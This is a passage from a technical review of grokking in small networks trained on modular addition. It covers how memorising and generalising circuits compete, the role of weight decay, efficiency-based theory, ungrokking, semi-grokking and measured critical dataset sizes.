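Each kind of removal damaged one ability and largely spared the other. Among the experiments described here, this comes closest to showing two circuits in separate sets of neurons. The separation was not complete, because some of the neurons that stored wrong labels also helped the generalising circuit. The wave-like neurons also produce unwanted terms in the logits, and without weight decay the other neurons helped to cancel these terms. Removing the other neurons therefore did not lower test loss steadily, even though test accuracy stayed high.

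Weight decay shifted the balance between memorising and generalising. On a wrongly labelled sum, the logits had two peaks, one at the wrong label and one at the true answer. Without weight decay, the wrong label's peak was higher. With moderate weight decay, the peaks were about equal, and the network reproduced only some of the wrong labels. With strong weight decay, the true answer's peak was higher on almost all of these sums. Accuracy then reached 100% on unseen sums but only about 65% on the training set, because the network no longer reproduced the wrong labels. Networks trained this way first fitted the whole training set and generalised, and later unlearned the wrong labels.

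By then, most of the memorising neurons had become wave-like. Batch normalisation, which rescales the neurons' outputs, had a similar effect, but it left the memorising neurons in place and reduced their outputs. Doshi and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on data with some wrong labels. More weight decay again made the embeddings more wave-like and favoured generalising over memorising, but they ran the removal experiments on the two-layer network.

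Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a different division in two-layer networks with ordinary neurons instead of squaring ones. They trained on half of all sums modulo 113, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. At that level, only about 1,280 training sums had correct labels, and the full network answered unseen sums poorly. Liu and Lu then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and the same frequency in its input weights. The filtered network answered nearly all unseen sums correctly, while a network built from the discarded frequencies still reproduced most of the wrong labels.

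The filter forces each neuron's weights into a wave, but it cannot supply the rule alone, because the waves also need the right offsets. In each neuron, the offsets of the waves for a and b must add up to the offset of the wave for the answer. Liu and Lu found that the filtered weights approximately met this condition, which the filter does not impose. The network must therefore have learned the rule, even though its memorised labels obscured it.

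Liu and Lu tried dividing the same kind of network into generalising and memorising neurons, but this improved test accuracy less than the filter did. They describe the two mechanisms as "deeply entangled at the neuronal level". Their networks differed from Doshi and colleagues' in several ways, including the type of neuron and the loss, so it is unclear which difference matters. In both studies, the rule and the stored labels could be separated by frequency. Whether they also occupy separate neurons seems to depend on the network.

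The rule cannot fit wrong labels, so a network must memorise them to reach perfect training accuracy. With correct labels, the generalising circuit can eventually produce all the answers, making the memorised ones redundant. These experiments show that one network can hold both mechanisms, but it may store 1,650 exceptions to a rule differently from how it memorises ordinary sums before it has learned any rule.

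### What is known about the memorising circuit

These studies reveal some properties of the memorising circuit, but none reverse-engineers it the way Nanda and colleagues did the generalising one.

A network may treat a + b and b + a alike before it generalises. Merrill and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition and on modular division, where the order of the numbers matters. Before the network generalised, test accuracy was near zero on division, but on addition it matched the share of test sums whose swapped version was in the training set. They therefore say that the network is not strictly memorising in this phase.

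He and colleagues found the same pattern in their two-layer network, although there it follows from the design, which adds the two inputs together before the neurons receive them. When they trained the network on 75% of the sums modulo 23, it first memorised those that appeared in both orders, probably because such sums count twice in the loss. Meanwhile, its accuracy on training sums that appeared in only one order dropped to zero, and it memorised these afterwards.

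In Liu and Lu's networks, accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly sooner than accuracy on the correct ones, under every optimiser they tried. They suggest that wrong labels initially give a larger training signal per example. In earlier studies, by contrast, networks fitted typical examples before exceptions.

Liu and Lu also found that memorised labels depend on the exact shape of the neurons' response more than the rule does. After training, they replaced the neurons' response function, which outputs zero for negative inputs, with either squaring or the mirror-image function, which outputs zero for positive inputs. Accuracy on unseen sums stayed the same or improved, while the networks reproduced fewer of the wrong labels. This suggests that stored exceptions rely on exactly where each neuron switches on.

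He and colleagues come closest to describing the weights of a memorising network trained on correct labels. They found that such a network already contains distorted waves. This describes the form of the weights but doesn't explain how they produce the right answer for a particular training sum. A full account would also predict which wrong answer the network gives to an unseen sum, and none of these studies provides one.

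In their explanation based on efficiency, Varma and colleagues assume that the possible circuits form two clusters, one that memorises and one that generalises, with nothing in between. A circuit that uses the fact that a + b equals b + a, or one built from distorted waves, looks like an intermediate case. The two-circuit picture therefore fits He and colleagues' network less well than Doshi and colleagues', where removing one mechanism left the other largely intact.

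## Why weight decay should favour the generalising circuit

Varma and colleagues attribute grokking to a difference in efficiency between the two circuits. If the generalising circuit needs less weight norm than the memorising circuit to produce the same logits, shifting norm to the generalising circuit reduces the weight-decay penalty without making the training answers worse. Test accuracy then rises as a by-product, since the loss doesn't include unseen examples.

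### Efficiency and the three ingredients

Dividing a circuit's correct logit by its weight norm doesn't give a fixed measure of its efficiency, because the ratio changes as the circuit gets stronger. In a κ-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant c multiplies the outputs by c^κ. With two layers, doubling the weights quadruples the logits, so the ratio doubles although the computation is the same.

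Varma and colleagues compare circuits that produce the same average logit. They write P for the norm a circuit needs to produce that logit, and the circuit with the lower P is more efficient.

Cross-entropy pushes the weights of both circuits up, and weight decay pulls them down. In an efficient circuit, a small increase in the weights adds a lot to the logits, so the upward push is strong. Its weights are also small for the logits they produce, so the downward pull is weak. Varma and colleagues conclude that the more efficient circuit should be the stronger one wherever training settles. They name three ingredients that together produce delayed generalisation:

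1. The task has both a memorising and a generalising circuit.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient, so it reaches the same training loss with a smaller norm.
3. The generalising circuit is slower to learn, so the memorising circuit dominates early in training.

The network ends up generalising because the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, but it does so late because it learns that circuit more slowly. Varma and colleagues assume this slower learning and list its cause as an open question.

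### Earlier versions of the idea

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues credited Shah (2021) with suggesting that generalising solutions reach a lower loss than overfitting ones, and that the training loss itself therefore favours generalising. In an appendix to their work on modular addition, Nanda and colleagues reasoned that memorising gets more complex with every added training example while the rule stays the same, so at some training set size the rule must become the simpler option. They also noted that one has to compare the two solutions at the same training loss, because either can have a large norm if its answers are confident enough.

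Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, came closest to the three ingredients. Double descent is a pattern in which test performance improves, worsens and then improves again as training time or model size increases. They treat a network as a collection of "patterns", each of which correctly classifies a growing share of the training examples:

p(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−α(t − b)))

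Here γ is the largest share the pattern can reach, α is its learning speed and b is the time at which it reaches half of γ. Each pattern has a score between 0 and 1 for how well it generalises. One pattern is a quick heuristic that generalises well. In modular division, for example, networks soon learn that zero divided by anything is zero, which briefly lifts test accuracy above chance. Another pattern soon fits the whole training set but generalises badly, and a third is learned slowly but generalises well.

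In this model, slow learning and good generalisation are not enough to bring test accuracy to 100%. Suppose a memorising pattern with a generalisation score of 0 and a generalising pattern with a score of 1 both classify every training example correctly. The model averages their scores, so test accuracy stalls at 50%. To reach 100%, Davies and colleagues label the generalising pattern "preferred", meaning that only it counts wherever it applies. They attribute this preference to inductive bias, the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others, but do not derive it. Varma and colleagues replace the preference with efficiency, which researchers can measure.

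Davies and colleagues speculate that weight decay speeds up generalisation by hindering memorisation. But in their experiments, the weight decay coefficient λ was typically 0.00001 and the learning rate 0.001. At those settings, weight decay removes only about 0.4% of a weight over 400,000 steps, so it can hardly be what favoured the generalising pattern in those runs.

### A simulation with two lookup tables

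Varma and colleagues built a minimal simulation to check that their three ingredients are enough to produce grokking. It contains no neural network. Both circuits are fixed lookup tables, and training can only change their strengths, w_G for the generalising table and w_M for the memorising one. (These are unrelated to the w that stood for a frequency in the trigonometric algorithm.)

On a training example, both tables add to the logit of the correct answer, which totals w_G + w_M, while the other 112 answers get logits of 0. On an unseen example, the generalising table gives the correct answer a logit of w_G, and the memorising table gives a wrong answer a logit of w_M. The simulated network therefore answers unseen examples correctly once w_G exceeds w_M.

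Varma and colleagues control how fast each circuit learns by making its strength the product of two factors, both of which gradient descent adjusts. Each factor's gradient is proportional to the other factor, so a circuit whose factors start near zero learns slowly. In the main run, the first factor starts at 0 for both circuits, and the second starts at 1 for the memorising circuit and 0.005 for the generalising one. The generalising circuit's strength grows 40,000 times more slowly at first, because the 0.005 both scales the first factor's gradient and multiplies that factor in the product. Growth speeds up as both factors increase.

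The last element is the weight norm of each circuit. Multiplying all the weights of a κ-layer network by c multiplies its outputs by c^κ, so Varma and colleagues assume that a circuit of strength w has a norm of P w^(1/κ). They set κ to 1.2, λ to 0.005 and the learning rate to 0.01 in all three runs.

| Run | P_G | P_M | Starting factor, generalising | Starting factor, memorising | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
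| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | Test loss falls late |
| Generalising circuit less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | Test loss stays high |
| Equal learning speeds | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Test loss falls together with training loss |

With all three ingredients, the generalising circuit began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500. It then took over from the memorising circuit, and the total norm fell. Removing the efficiency advantage prevented generalisation, and removing the difference in speed eliminated the delay.

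Varma and colleagues put the ingredients into the simulation by hand, so it shows that the ingredients are sufficient but not that real networks have them. They present the simulation as a check on the logic, not as a quantitative model of any actual network.

### How the circuits divide the work

The same set-up shows how much of the memorising circuit should remain at the end. Suppose the two circuits together give the correct answer a logit of z, so that w_G + w_M = z. Cross-entropy on the training examples depends only on z, so the best way to divide z between the circuits is the one with the lowest squared norm:

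P_G² w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² w_M^(2/κ)

If κ is below 2, each additional unit of logit from a circuit costs more than the previous one. At the optimum, an additional unit must cost the same from either circuit, since otherwise shifting some of the work would save norm. Setting the two derivatives equal gives

P_G² w_G^(2/κ − 1) = P_M² w_M^(2/κ − 1)

and therefore

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

In the main run, P_M/P_G is 2 and κ is 1.2, so the exponent is 3 and the ratio is 8 to 1. If κ is above 2, each additional unit of logit from a circuit adds less squared norm than the previous one, so the total is smallest when a single circuit produces the whole logit. The following table gives the squared norm for several ways of producing a total logit of 9, with P_G = 1 and P_M = 2.

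| Generalising logit | Memorising logit | κ = 1.2 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 38.9 | 9 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 36 | 12 | 8 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 61.3 | 22.5 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 9 | 155.8 | 36 | 17.3 |

Varma and colleagues prove the general result for any number of circuits that produce identical logits on the training set. For κ below 2, the optimal strength of each circuit is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)), which agrees with the ratio above. For κ of 2 or more, every circuit less efficient than the best one has an optimal strength of zero.

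With κ = 1.2, the memorising circuit should never disappear completely. That need not harm test accuracy, because when the generalising circuit is 8 times as strong, the right answer to an unseen example has a logit of 8 and the memorising circuit's wrong answer has a logit of 1. The formula also implies that the generalising circuit should eventually grow a little in the second run, where Varma and colleagues describe it as never growing. Its optimal strength there is one eighth of the memorising circuit's, which is not enough to correct any answers.

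The right value of κ for a real network is unclear. If κ is the number of layers of weights, it should exceed 2 even in a one-layer transformer, which multiplies its inputs by more than two matrices in succession, and one circuit should take over completely. Yet Varma and colleagues observed networks whose test accuracy settled at a middling level, which suggests a mixture of the two circuits. They also found that the ratio of the generalising to the memorising logit increased smoothly with the size of the training set, as the formula predicts for κ below 2. The layer count is only a rough guide to κ in a transformer, because information can bypass some layers and attention shares do not scale in proportion to the weights.

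The predicted ratio is also extremely sensitive to κ. If the generalising circuit is twice as efficient, the ratio is 8 to 1 at κ = 1.2 but about 262,000 to 1 at κ = 1.8. The theory therefore predicts which circuit should be stronger much more reliably than it predicts the ratio.

When κ is above 2, the first small amount of logit from a new circuit adds a disproportionately large weight decay penalty. A network that has only memorised could therefore get stuck, even though switching completely to the generalising circuit would lower its loss. The theorem identifies the best possible mixture of circuits, but does not show that gradient descent reaches it. Chughtai and colleagues' permutation networks, for example, often learned the less efficient of two generalising circuits.

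### Why the size of the training set matters

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the generalising circuit is more efficient. To explain why it should be, Varma and colleagues consider adding one example to the training set and training again.

Adding an example to the training set should not, on average, produce a more efficient network than the old one. A more efficient network would also have had a lower total loss on the original examples, so training on those should have found it. If the old network already gives the right answer to the new example, the loss hardly changes and the same network remains the best solution. Otherwise, the new network needs extra norm to fit the example.

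Enlarging the training set should not change a generalising circuit's efficiency, because the circuit already answers the new examples correctly. A memorising circuit has to store nearly every new example, so its efficiency should fall as the training set grows. With only a handful of examples, memorising them is presumably more efficient than implementing the rule. At some larger size, the two circuits should be equally efficient, and Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size, D_crit.

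In a simple model, each stored example uses its own weights and adds the same amount s to the memorising circuit's squared norm, so that P_M² = sD, where D is the size of the training set. The generalising circuit's squared norm, P_G², stays fixed as D grows. The two are equal at D_crit = P_G²/s, and above that size the generalising circuit has the smaller norm. Varma and colleagues note that a task with few possible inputs may have too few examples to exceed D_crit.

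A theorem about a different kind of network supports the idea that storing answers takes a larger weight norm than computing them by a rule. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) relates the smallest weight norm with which a network can compute a function to K, the length of the shortest program for that function. As K increases, the smallest squared norm approaches a constant times K/log₂K. Random answers modulo 113 take about 6.8 bits each to store, so a program that lists them gets longer with every answer, while a program for modular addition stays the same length.

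The theorem covers transformers that apply the same block repeatedly and whose weights have limited precision, not the one-layer networks in these experiments. It also concerns the norm a network needs to give the right answers, whereas efficiency concerns the norm it needs to produce logits of a given size. The theorem describes the best possible network, so it does not establish which network training will find.

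### Why the critical size should not depend on λ

The formula for the optimal mixture does not contain λ. Stronger weight decay multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it lowers the total logit but does not change the proportion each circuit contributes. Varma and colleagues therefore predict that D_crit is the same for any positive λ, although λ may still affect how long generalisation takes.

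Weight decay does affect when a network generalises. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a power law to 297 runs that generalised late and found that the time to generalise was proportional to λ^(−0.64), where λ is the strength of weight decay. According to that fit, making weight decay ten times stronger cuts the time to less than a quarter. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a sweep over eight values of λ, with a modulus of 97 and ten runs at each value.

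| λ | Runs that generalised | Average step at which they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

The predicted independence from λ concerns networks that have finished training, so it does not necessarily conflict with these results, in which generalisation clearly depended on λ. The runs with weak decay may have been too short, because with λ = 0.01 and the learning rate of 0.001 used here, weight decay takes about 69,000 steps to halve a weight that receives no other updates. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* attributes the failures at λ = 2 and above to a penalty too strong for the network to learn the task reliably. The independence from λ can therefore hold only where weight decay is weak enough for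 the network to fit its data and training continues long enough for the circuits to reach their final balance.

### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues derived four predictions, which they tested mainly by changing the amount of training data.

1. As the training set grows, a memorising circuit needs more norm to produce the same logit, while a generalising circuit does not.
2. If a network that generalises continues training on far fewer than D_crit examples, it returns to memorisation. They call this ungrokking, and expect final test accuracy to change sharply at around D_crit.
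3. The final test accuracy after ungrokking does not depend on λ.
4. A network trained on about D_crit examples may generalise late and only partially, which they call semi-grokking.

Semi-grokking does not strictly follow from the theory. When the two circuits are equally efficient, a mixture is optimal only if κ is below 2. Otherwise, one circuit should take over completely, and the network would generalise either fully or not at all.

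The predictions about ungrokking are more distinctive. Researchers already knew that networks can lose an ability when trained on something else, which is called catastrophic forgetting. That usually involves new training examples, whereas ungrokking should occur even if the only change is to remove examples from the original training set. The theory that generalising circuits are simply hard to find would not predict this, because the network already has one at the start.

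### Do the circuits need to be separate?

The simulation adds the squared norms of the two circuits, which is exact only if they use different weights. If A and B are the contributions that the two circuits make to the same set of weights, then

||A + B||² = ||A||² + ||B||² + 2A·B

The last term is zero when the circuits use different weights. When they share weights, it can make the weight decay penalty on the combination lower or higher than the sum of the penalties on each circuit, which changes the optimal mixture. The two mechanisms were largely in different neurons in Doshi and colleagues' networks, but not in Liu and Lu's, so the assumption of separate weights fits some networks better than others.

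The role of weight decay does not depend on dividing the network into circuits. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proves that once a network fits its training data, training with very weak weight decay keeps it close to the set of weights that fit the data perfectly, and moves it along that set in the direction that reduces the weight norm fastest. The proof assumes squared-error loss, very small steps and a smooth network with enough weights to fit every example. Boursier and colleagues independently obtained a similar result.

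The simplest case has two weights and one training example. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has to learn addition from 1 + 1 = 2. Any pair of weights that add up to 2 fits this example. Starting from (−1, 1), training reaches a point near (0, 2) within about ten steps. The training loss is then very low, but the model ignores its first input. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights towards (1, 1), which is the pair with the smallest norm that fits the example and also the rule for addition. The model generalises late even though it has no separate memorising and generalising circuits.

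Generalisation in this example depends on the smallest solution also being the right one. If the rule were "double the first number", the same training example would fit it, and weight decay would still lead to the wrong solution, (1, 1). Minimising the norm therefore explains late generalisation only on tasks where the rule is a low-norm way to fit the data. Showing that this holds for modular addition requires measuring the circuits' efficiency.

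### Circuits between memorisation and the rule

In Varma and colleagues' account, test accuracy jumps because no circuits lie between the memorising and the generalising clusters. If there were intermediate circuits, accuracy could climb gradually through a series of partly general solutions.

A table that stores one answer for both a + b and b + a is an intermediate case. With 30% of all sums in the training set, it needs about 15% fewer entries than a table that stores every sum separately. If each entry adds the same amount to the weight norm, the shared table is somewhat more efficient. But its norm still grows with the training set, so weight decay should favour the rule when the training set is large enough.

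There may also be a range of generalising circuits. Some of Varma and colleagues' runs paused at a middling test accuracy before improving again. They suspect that training was finding a series of generalising circuits, each more efficient but slower to learn than the last. They also found that the random starting weights affect which circuits training finds, and therefore the critical size, D_crit, which they describe as "an oversimplified concept". These results are consistent with weight decay favouring efficient circuits, but they mean that one should expect a range of critical sizes instead of a single threshold.

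### Influences other than the norm

Besides weight norm, Varma and colleagues mention two other constraints on a network, the limited room for information in some layers and interference between circuits. Either could favour a circuit that needs more weight norm. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) disputes their account on the grounds that networks can generalise late without weight decay and while their weight norm increases. Varma and colleagues suspect that in such cases gradient descent itself favours the generalising circuit.

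*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that, even with weight decay, a falling norm could be a consequence of generalisation, because the network might first find the generalising solution, which then allows its norm to fall without loss of accuracy. Smaller weights also raise the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the weights it changes. Weight decay could therefore speed up generalisation by making the network's features easier to change, regardless of which circuit is more efficient.

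*Grokking Can Be Steered* compares learning rules in a way that bears on cause and effect. A network's weights can change in many directions without affecting its outputs on the training examples. Weight decay normally removes weight that has built up in those directions, but some learning rules that do not follow the gradient of the loss exactly can hold it there. Feedback alignment, one such rule, sends error signals back through fixed random connections. Networks trained with it fitted the training data for modular addition but stayed near zero test accuracy over 15,000 epochs. Across nine configurations with three runs each, the amount of weight left in these directions separated the networks that generalised from those that did not, with no overlap.

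That correlation could reflect causation in either direction, but the comparison included rules designed to test this, which add an extra component to the learning signal. Networks generalised when the extra component was redrawn or faded over time, but not when it stayed fixed. This suggests that weight decay helps by removing weight that the training answers do not need, and that blocking this removal can prevent generalisation. It does not show that the generalising circuit is more efficient, which requires measuring how much norm each circuit needs as the training set grows.

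## Experiments that change the amount of training data

Varma and colleagues predicted that a larger training set raises the weight norm needed for memorising but not the norm needed for the rule. To test this, they measured each norm in networks that contained, as far as possible, only the corresponding circuit.

### How much norm each circuit needs

To obtain memorising networks, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on sums modulo 113 with completely random labels. These labels follow no rule, so they assumed that the trained network's entire weight norm was due to memorisation. To obtain generalising networks, they trained on large sets of correctly labelled sums and kept the networks in which more than 95% of the logits' norm came from the 56 cosine waves of the trigonometric algorithm.

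That check is strict for most training-set sizes. A pure lookup table that contained 30% of all sums and gave every wrong answer a logit of zero would have about 55% of its logit norm in those waves. It would need to contain over 90% of the sums to pass.

Varma and colleagues varied λ, the training-set size D and the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They sorted the runs into six bands by the size of the correct logit and plotted weight norm against D within each band. As predicted, the curves were flat for the generalising networks and rose for the memorising networks, where storing more labels at the same logit took a larger norm.

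Individual runs varied a great deal. Among the generalising networks, larger norms seemed to go with larger logits only when runs with the same seed and the same D were compared. Varma and colleagues suspect that different seeds lead to circuits of different efficiency, for example because the circuits use different key frequencies. The memorising networks covered a much wider range of norms, and some at the extreme were more efficient than generalising networks.

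Using random labels may also overstate the norm needed to memorise real sums. A network that memorises correct answers can store a + b and b + a together, which may not be possible with random labels. If memorising real sums takes less norm than measured, the two circuits become equally efficient at a larger training set size. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of both trends than for the location of D_crit, the point where they cross.

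### Ungrokking

The prediction that removing examples will bring memorisation back is easier to test, because the network has already learned the rule. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then continued training on a random subset and measured accuracy on the sums they had removed. This accuracy shows whether the network still applies the rule to sums it no longer trains on.

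With a large enough subset, accuracy on the removed sums stayed high. Below a certain size, it fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining training sums stayed perfect. The drop was sharp, and the curves for different values of λ almost coincided, as the theory predicts. A more detailed set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 sums, or 3 to 12% of the total, with ten seeds each. Networks trained on the smallest subsets lost the rule, and some at intermediate sizes settled at middling accuracy.

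They repeated the experiment on nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and permutation groups, continuing training for 100,000 steps on the reduced set. In many cases, though not all, accuracy fell below 100%, often to nearly zero. The threshold was independent of λ for most tasks. Some of the exceptions may have arisen because every run had the same number of steps, and weak weight decay needs longer to shift norm from one circuit to another.

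In the same runs, at a fixed weight norm, the ratio of the generalising to the memorising logit spanned six orders of magnitude as D grew. In the simple model where P_M² is proportional to D, this ratio grows as D^(κ/(2 − κ)). A millionfold change over a less than fourfold range of D would require a κ of about 1.8, close to the value of 2 at which one circuit takes over completely. This estimate is rough because the split of the logits is imperfect, but a κ this close to 2 would explain why test accuracy changes so sharply although the mixture changes smoothly.

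Networks can also lose a rule when training simply continues long after generalisation. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that test accuracy fell substantially in this situation, both in an MLP and on modular addition. Weight decay made the fall smaller in the MLP. But longer training alone cannot explain ungrokking, because Varma and colleagues' networks kept the rule when training continued on larger subsets.

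A language model can also lose a rule while its data stay the same. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a model with 11.5 million weights on web text and tested whether it continued "Sue cried because" with "she" or "he". By step 925 it chose the pronoun that matched the name in 94% of held-out cases, but between steps 3,500 and 4,400 it did so in almost none, because a general preference for "he" had overridden the rule. On a collection of simple children's stories, where the text supports the rule more often, the rule survived in all nine runs. When Li and Sreedhar edited the stories so that every example that had supported the rule now contradicted it, all three networks lost the rule.

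As in ungrokking, one mechanism displaces another. But here the mechanism that won follows a common pattern in the text instead of recalling memorised examples. Li and Sreedhar attribute the outcome to how often the text supports the rule, and they did not measure weight norm. The effect is related to ungrokking, but it does not replicate the experiment on modular addition.

### Semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues had difficulty producing semi-grokking, the late and partial generalisation that they thought possible near D_crit. Networks take extremely long to generalise from so few examples, and D_crit varies with the seed. The two circuits must also be almost evenly matched for partial generalisation, because test accuracy changes steeply with the mixture of the two.

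They therefore trained models with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, somewhat above their estimate of D_crit, and relied on chance to make the two circuits evenly matched in some runs. At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended at intermediate test accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs, or paused at several levels, before generalising completely.

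Memorised answers to swapped sums (b + a for a + b) cannot explain these accuracies. When the network trains on 2,000 of the 12,769 sums, the training set contains the swapped version of only about 16% of the unseen sums. A network that gets 83% of unseen sums right must be using the rule for most of them.

Varma and colleagues describe in detail one run with 1,532 training examples. Its test accuracy rose to about 55% at epoch 8 million and stayed there for another 10 million epochs. Then the weight norm dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100%, as one would expect if training had found a more efficient generalising circuit. At epoch 32 million, test loss rose again, for reasons they do not know.

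At Varma and colleagues' standard settings, weight decay halves an unsupported weight in about 690 steps, so the plateau at 55% lasted over 14,000 halving times. The network had therefore settled into a stable state and was not just slow to shed old weights. That state eventually ended, and they expect that many of the six remaining cases would also have generalised fully with more training. Their results show that long-lived mixtures exist, but are weaker evidence that a mixture is the best solution at D_crit.

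### Dependence on the starting point

How many examples a network needs to reach intermediate accuracy depends on its initial weights. One of the networks trained from scratch reached a test accuracy of about 70% with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that started with the generalising circuit needed 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call D_crit oversimplified partly for this reason.

Varma and colleagues found that, in all their ungrokking runs, the network that began with the generalising circuit reached a lower final training loss than one trained from scratch on the same data. Training therefore does not always find the solution with the lowest total loss, and the solution it finds can depend on the starting weights.

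Training on all the sums may produce a more efficient generalising circuit than training on a few. In the simple model, D_crit is proportional to the squared norm of the generalising circuit, so lowering the threshold from 2,000 to between 800 and 1,000 would require a generalising circuit whose norm is about 30 to 37% smaller. This seems possible, given how much efficiency varied between seeds. Each pair of circuits would then have its own D_crit.

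The barrier that can trap a network in its current circuit when κ is above 2 would have a similar effect. Networks trained from scratch would still memorise at dataset sizes somewhat above the true D_crit, and networks that already generalise would continue to generalise somewhat below it. If this explanation is right, D_crit lies between the two measured thresholds.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this kind of trapping in linear networks. A network settles on a partial solution with one component, and both training and test error fall abruptly when it escapes to a solution with two components. The comparison is limited because the linear network's training error stays high until it escapes, whereas a memorising transformer already has perfect training accuracy. Varma and colleagues also used the whole training set at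 every step, which removes the usual source of noise, the random choice of examples.

Both explanations are consistent with the claim that more data favours the generalising circuit, which held from either starting point. But they weaken the case for using a single number to predict the outcome. Ungrokking experiments measure how much data a network needs to keep the rule, while training from scratch measures how much it needs to find the rule within the time allowed. The close agreement between different values of λ is evidence only about the amount needed to keep the rule.

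### Thresholds in later experiments

Later work mostly measures how many examples a network needs to find the rule. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) defines the critical data size as the smallest training set with which a network fits its training data and reaches its normal final test accuracy. This definition does not refer to circuits or their efficiency. On addition modulo 113, a one-layer transformer trained on 2,000 examples generalised fully after about 3,500 steps. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, its test accuracy stayed below 50%. With much more data, it generalised after about 500 steps, almost as soon as it had fitted the training set.

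*Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, the smallest share of the sums at which all five seeds reach perfect test accuracy.

| Modulus | Share of all sums needed | Number of sums |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 33% | 728 |
| 79 | 25% | 1,560 |
| 113 | 23% | 2,936 |
| 211 | 20% | 8,904 |

The required share of possible examples falls as the modulus grows, but the required number rises. These thresholds apply to one network design, one optimiser and a limited training time, and a single failed seed can raise them.

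Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, looked for semi-grokking with 2,000 to 4,000 examples and 11 seeds per setting. Networks with a width of 64 (the length of the list of numbers at each token) had intermediate average accuracy between 2,000 and 3,000 examples. An average of 50% could mean that half the networks generalised and half did not, but they also show a single network, with a width of 32 and 3,000 examples, that paused at several levels of accuracy. This independently supports partial generalisation after a delay, although they did not measure the circuits inside the network. Their results on "ungrokking" do not repeat the experiment of removing examples, because they use the term for networks that never generalise.

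The studies of addition modulo 113 give quite different thresholds.

| Study | Start and criterion | Number of sums |
|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues | Generalising network, ends near 70% | 800 to 1,000 |
| Varma and colleagues | From scratch, reaches about 70% | About 2,000 |
| Zhu and colleagues | From scratch, generalises fully | 2,000 |
| *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* | From scratch, all five seeds perfect | 2,936 |
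| Huang and colleagues | From scratch, width 64, near-perfect average | 3,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | From scratch, width 32, near-perfect average | 4,000 |

Different criteria explain only some of the spread. With the same width, learning rate and λ, Zhu and colleagues' network generalised from 2,000 examples in thousands of steps, while many of Varma and colleagues' runs with similar amounts of data took millions. Some other detail of the network or its starting weights must matter.

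*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) found a sharp threshold in the amount of training data a much smaller transformer, with 11,856 weights, needed to generalise. One task was to compute ab + cd mod 10 from four digits, which gives 10,000 possible inputs. None of ten runs with different seeds generalised with about 800 training examples, four did with 2,000, and all ten did with 3,000. When the modulus was 8, all ten generalised with 2,000 examples. As in modular addition, more possible answers required more examples.

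Most of Ootani's individual networks ended at either chance or near-perfect accuracy, as expected if one circuit takes over completely. This suggests that lasting mixtures are not the usual outcome near a threshold. However, the runs lasted at most 1,500 epochs, and generalisation followed memorisation so closely that the task may not involve the same slow competition.

Ootani also repeated runs with the same seed but a different number of processor threads. This changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. In 49 of 300 cases, it changed whether the network generalised, although the overall success rate stayed about the same. So a single run near a threshold is weak evidence about which circuit training favours.

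### Learning from a network that already generalises

*When Data Falls Short* (2025), by Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, tests whether a network that generalises can help another to generalise from too little data. They first trained a one-layer transformer on 35% of the sums modulo 113. They then used it as the teacher for a second network, the student, which learned addition or subtraction modulo 107. In this method, called knowledge distillation, the student learns from the teacher's output probabilities as well as from the correct answers.

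The teacher's answers would often be wrong for the student because their moduli differ. Singh and colleagues avoided this by writing each problem in the order a, b, operation, modulus, and having the student imitate the teacher's output at the operation's position. By then the network has received both numbers but not the modulus, so its output can represent how to combine them without depending on the modulus 113.

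| Share of the sums modulo 107 | Trained from scratch | Trained with a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (about 3,430) | Generalises late with weight decay, but not without it in 15,000 steps | Generalises sooner, with or without weight decay |
| 25% (about 2,860) | Does not generalise | Generalises |
| 20% (about 2,290) | Does not generalise in 30,000 steps | Generalises quickly, and better with weight decay |

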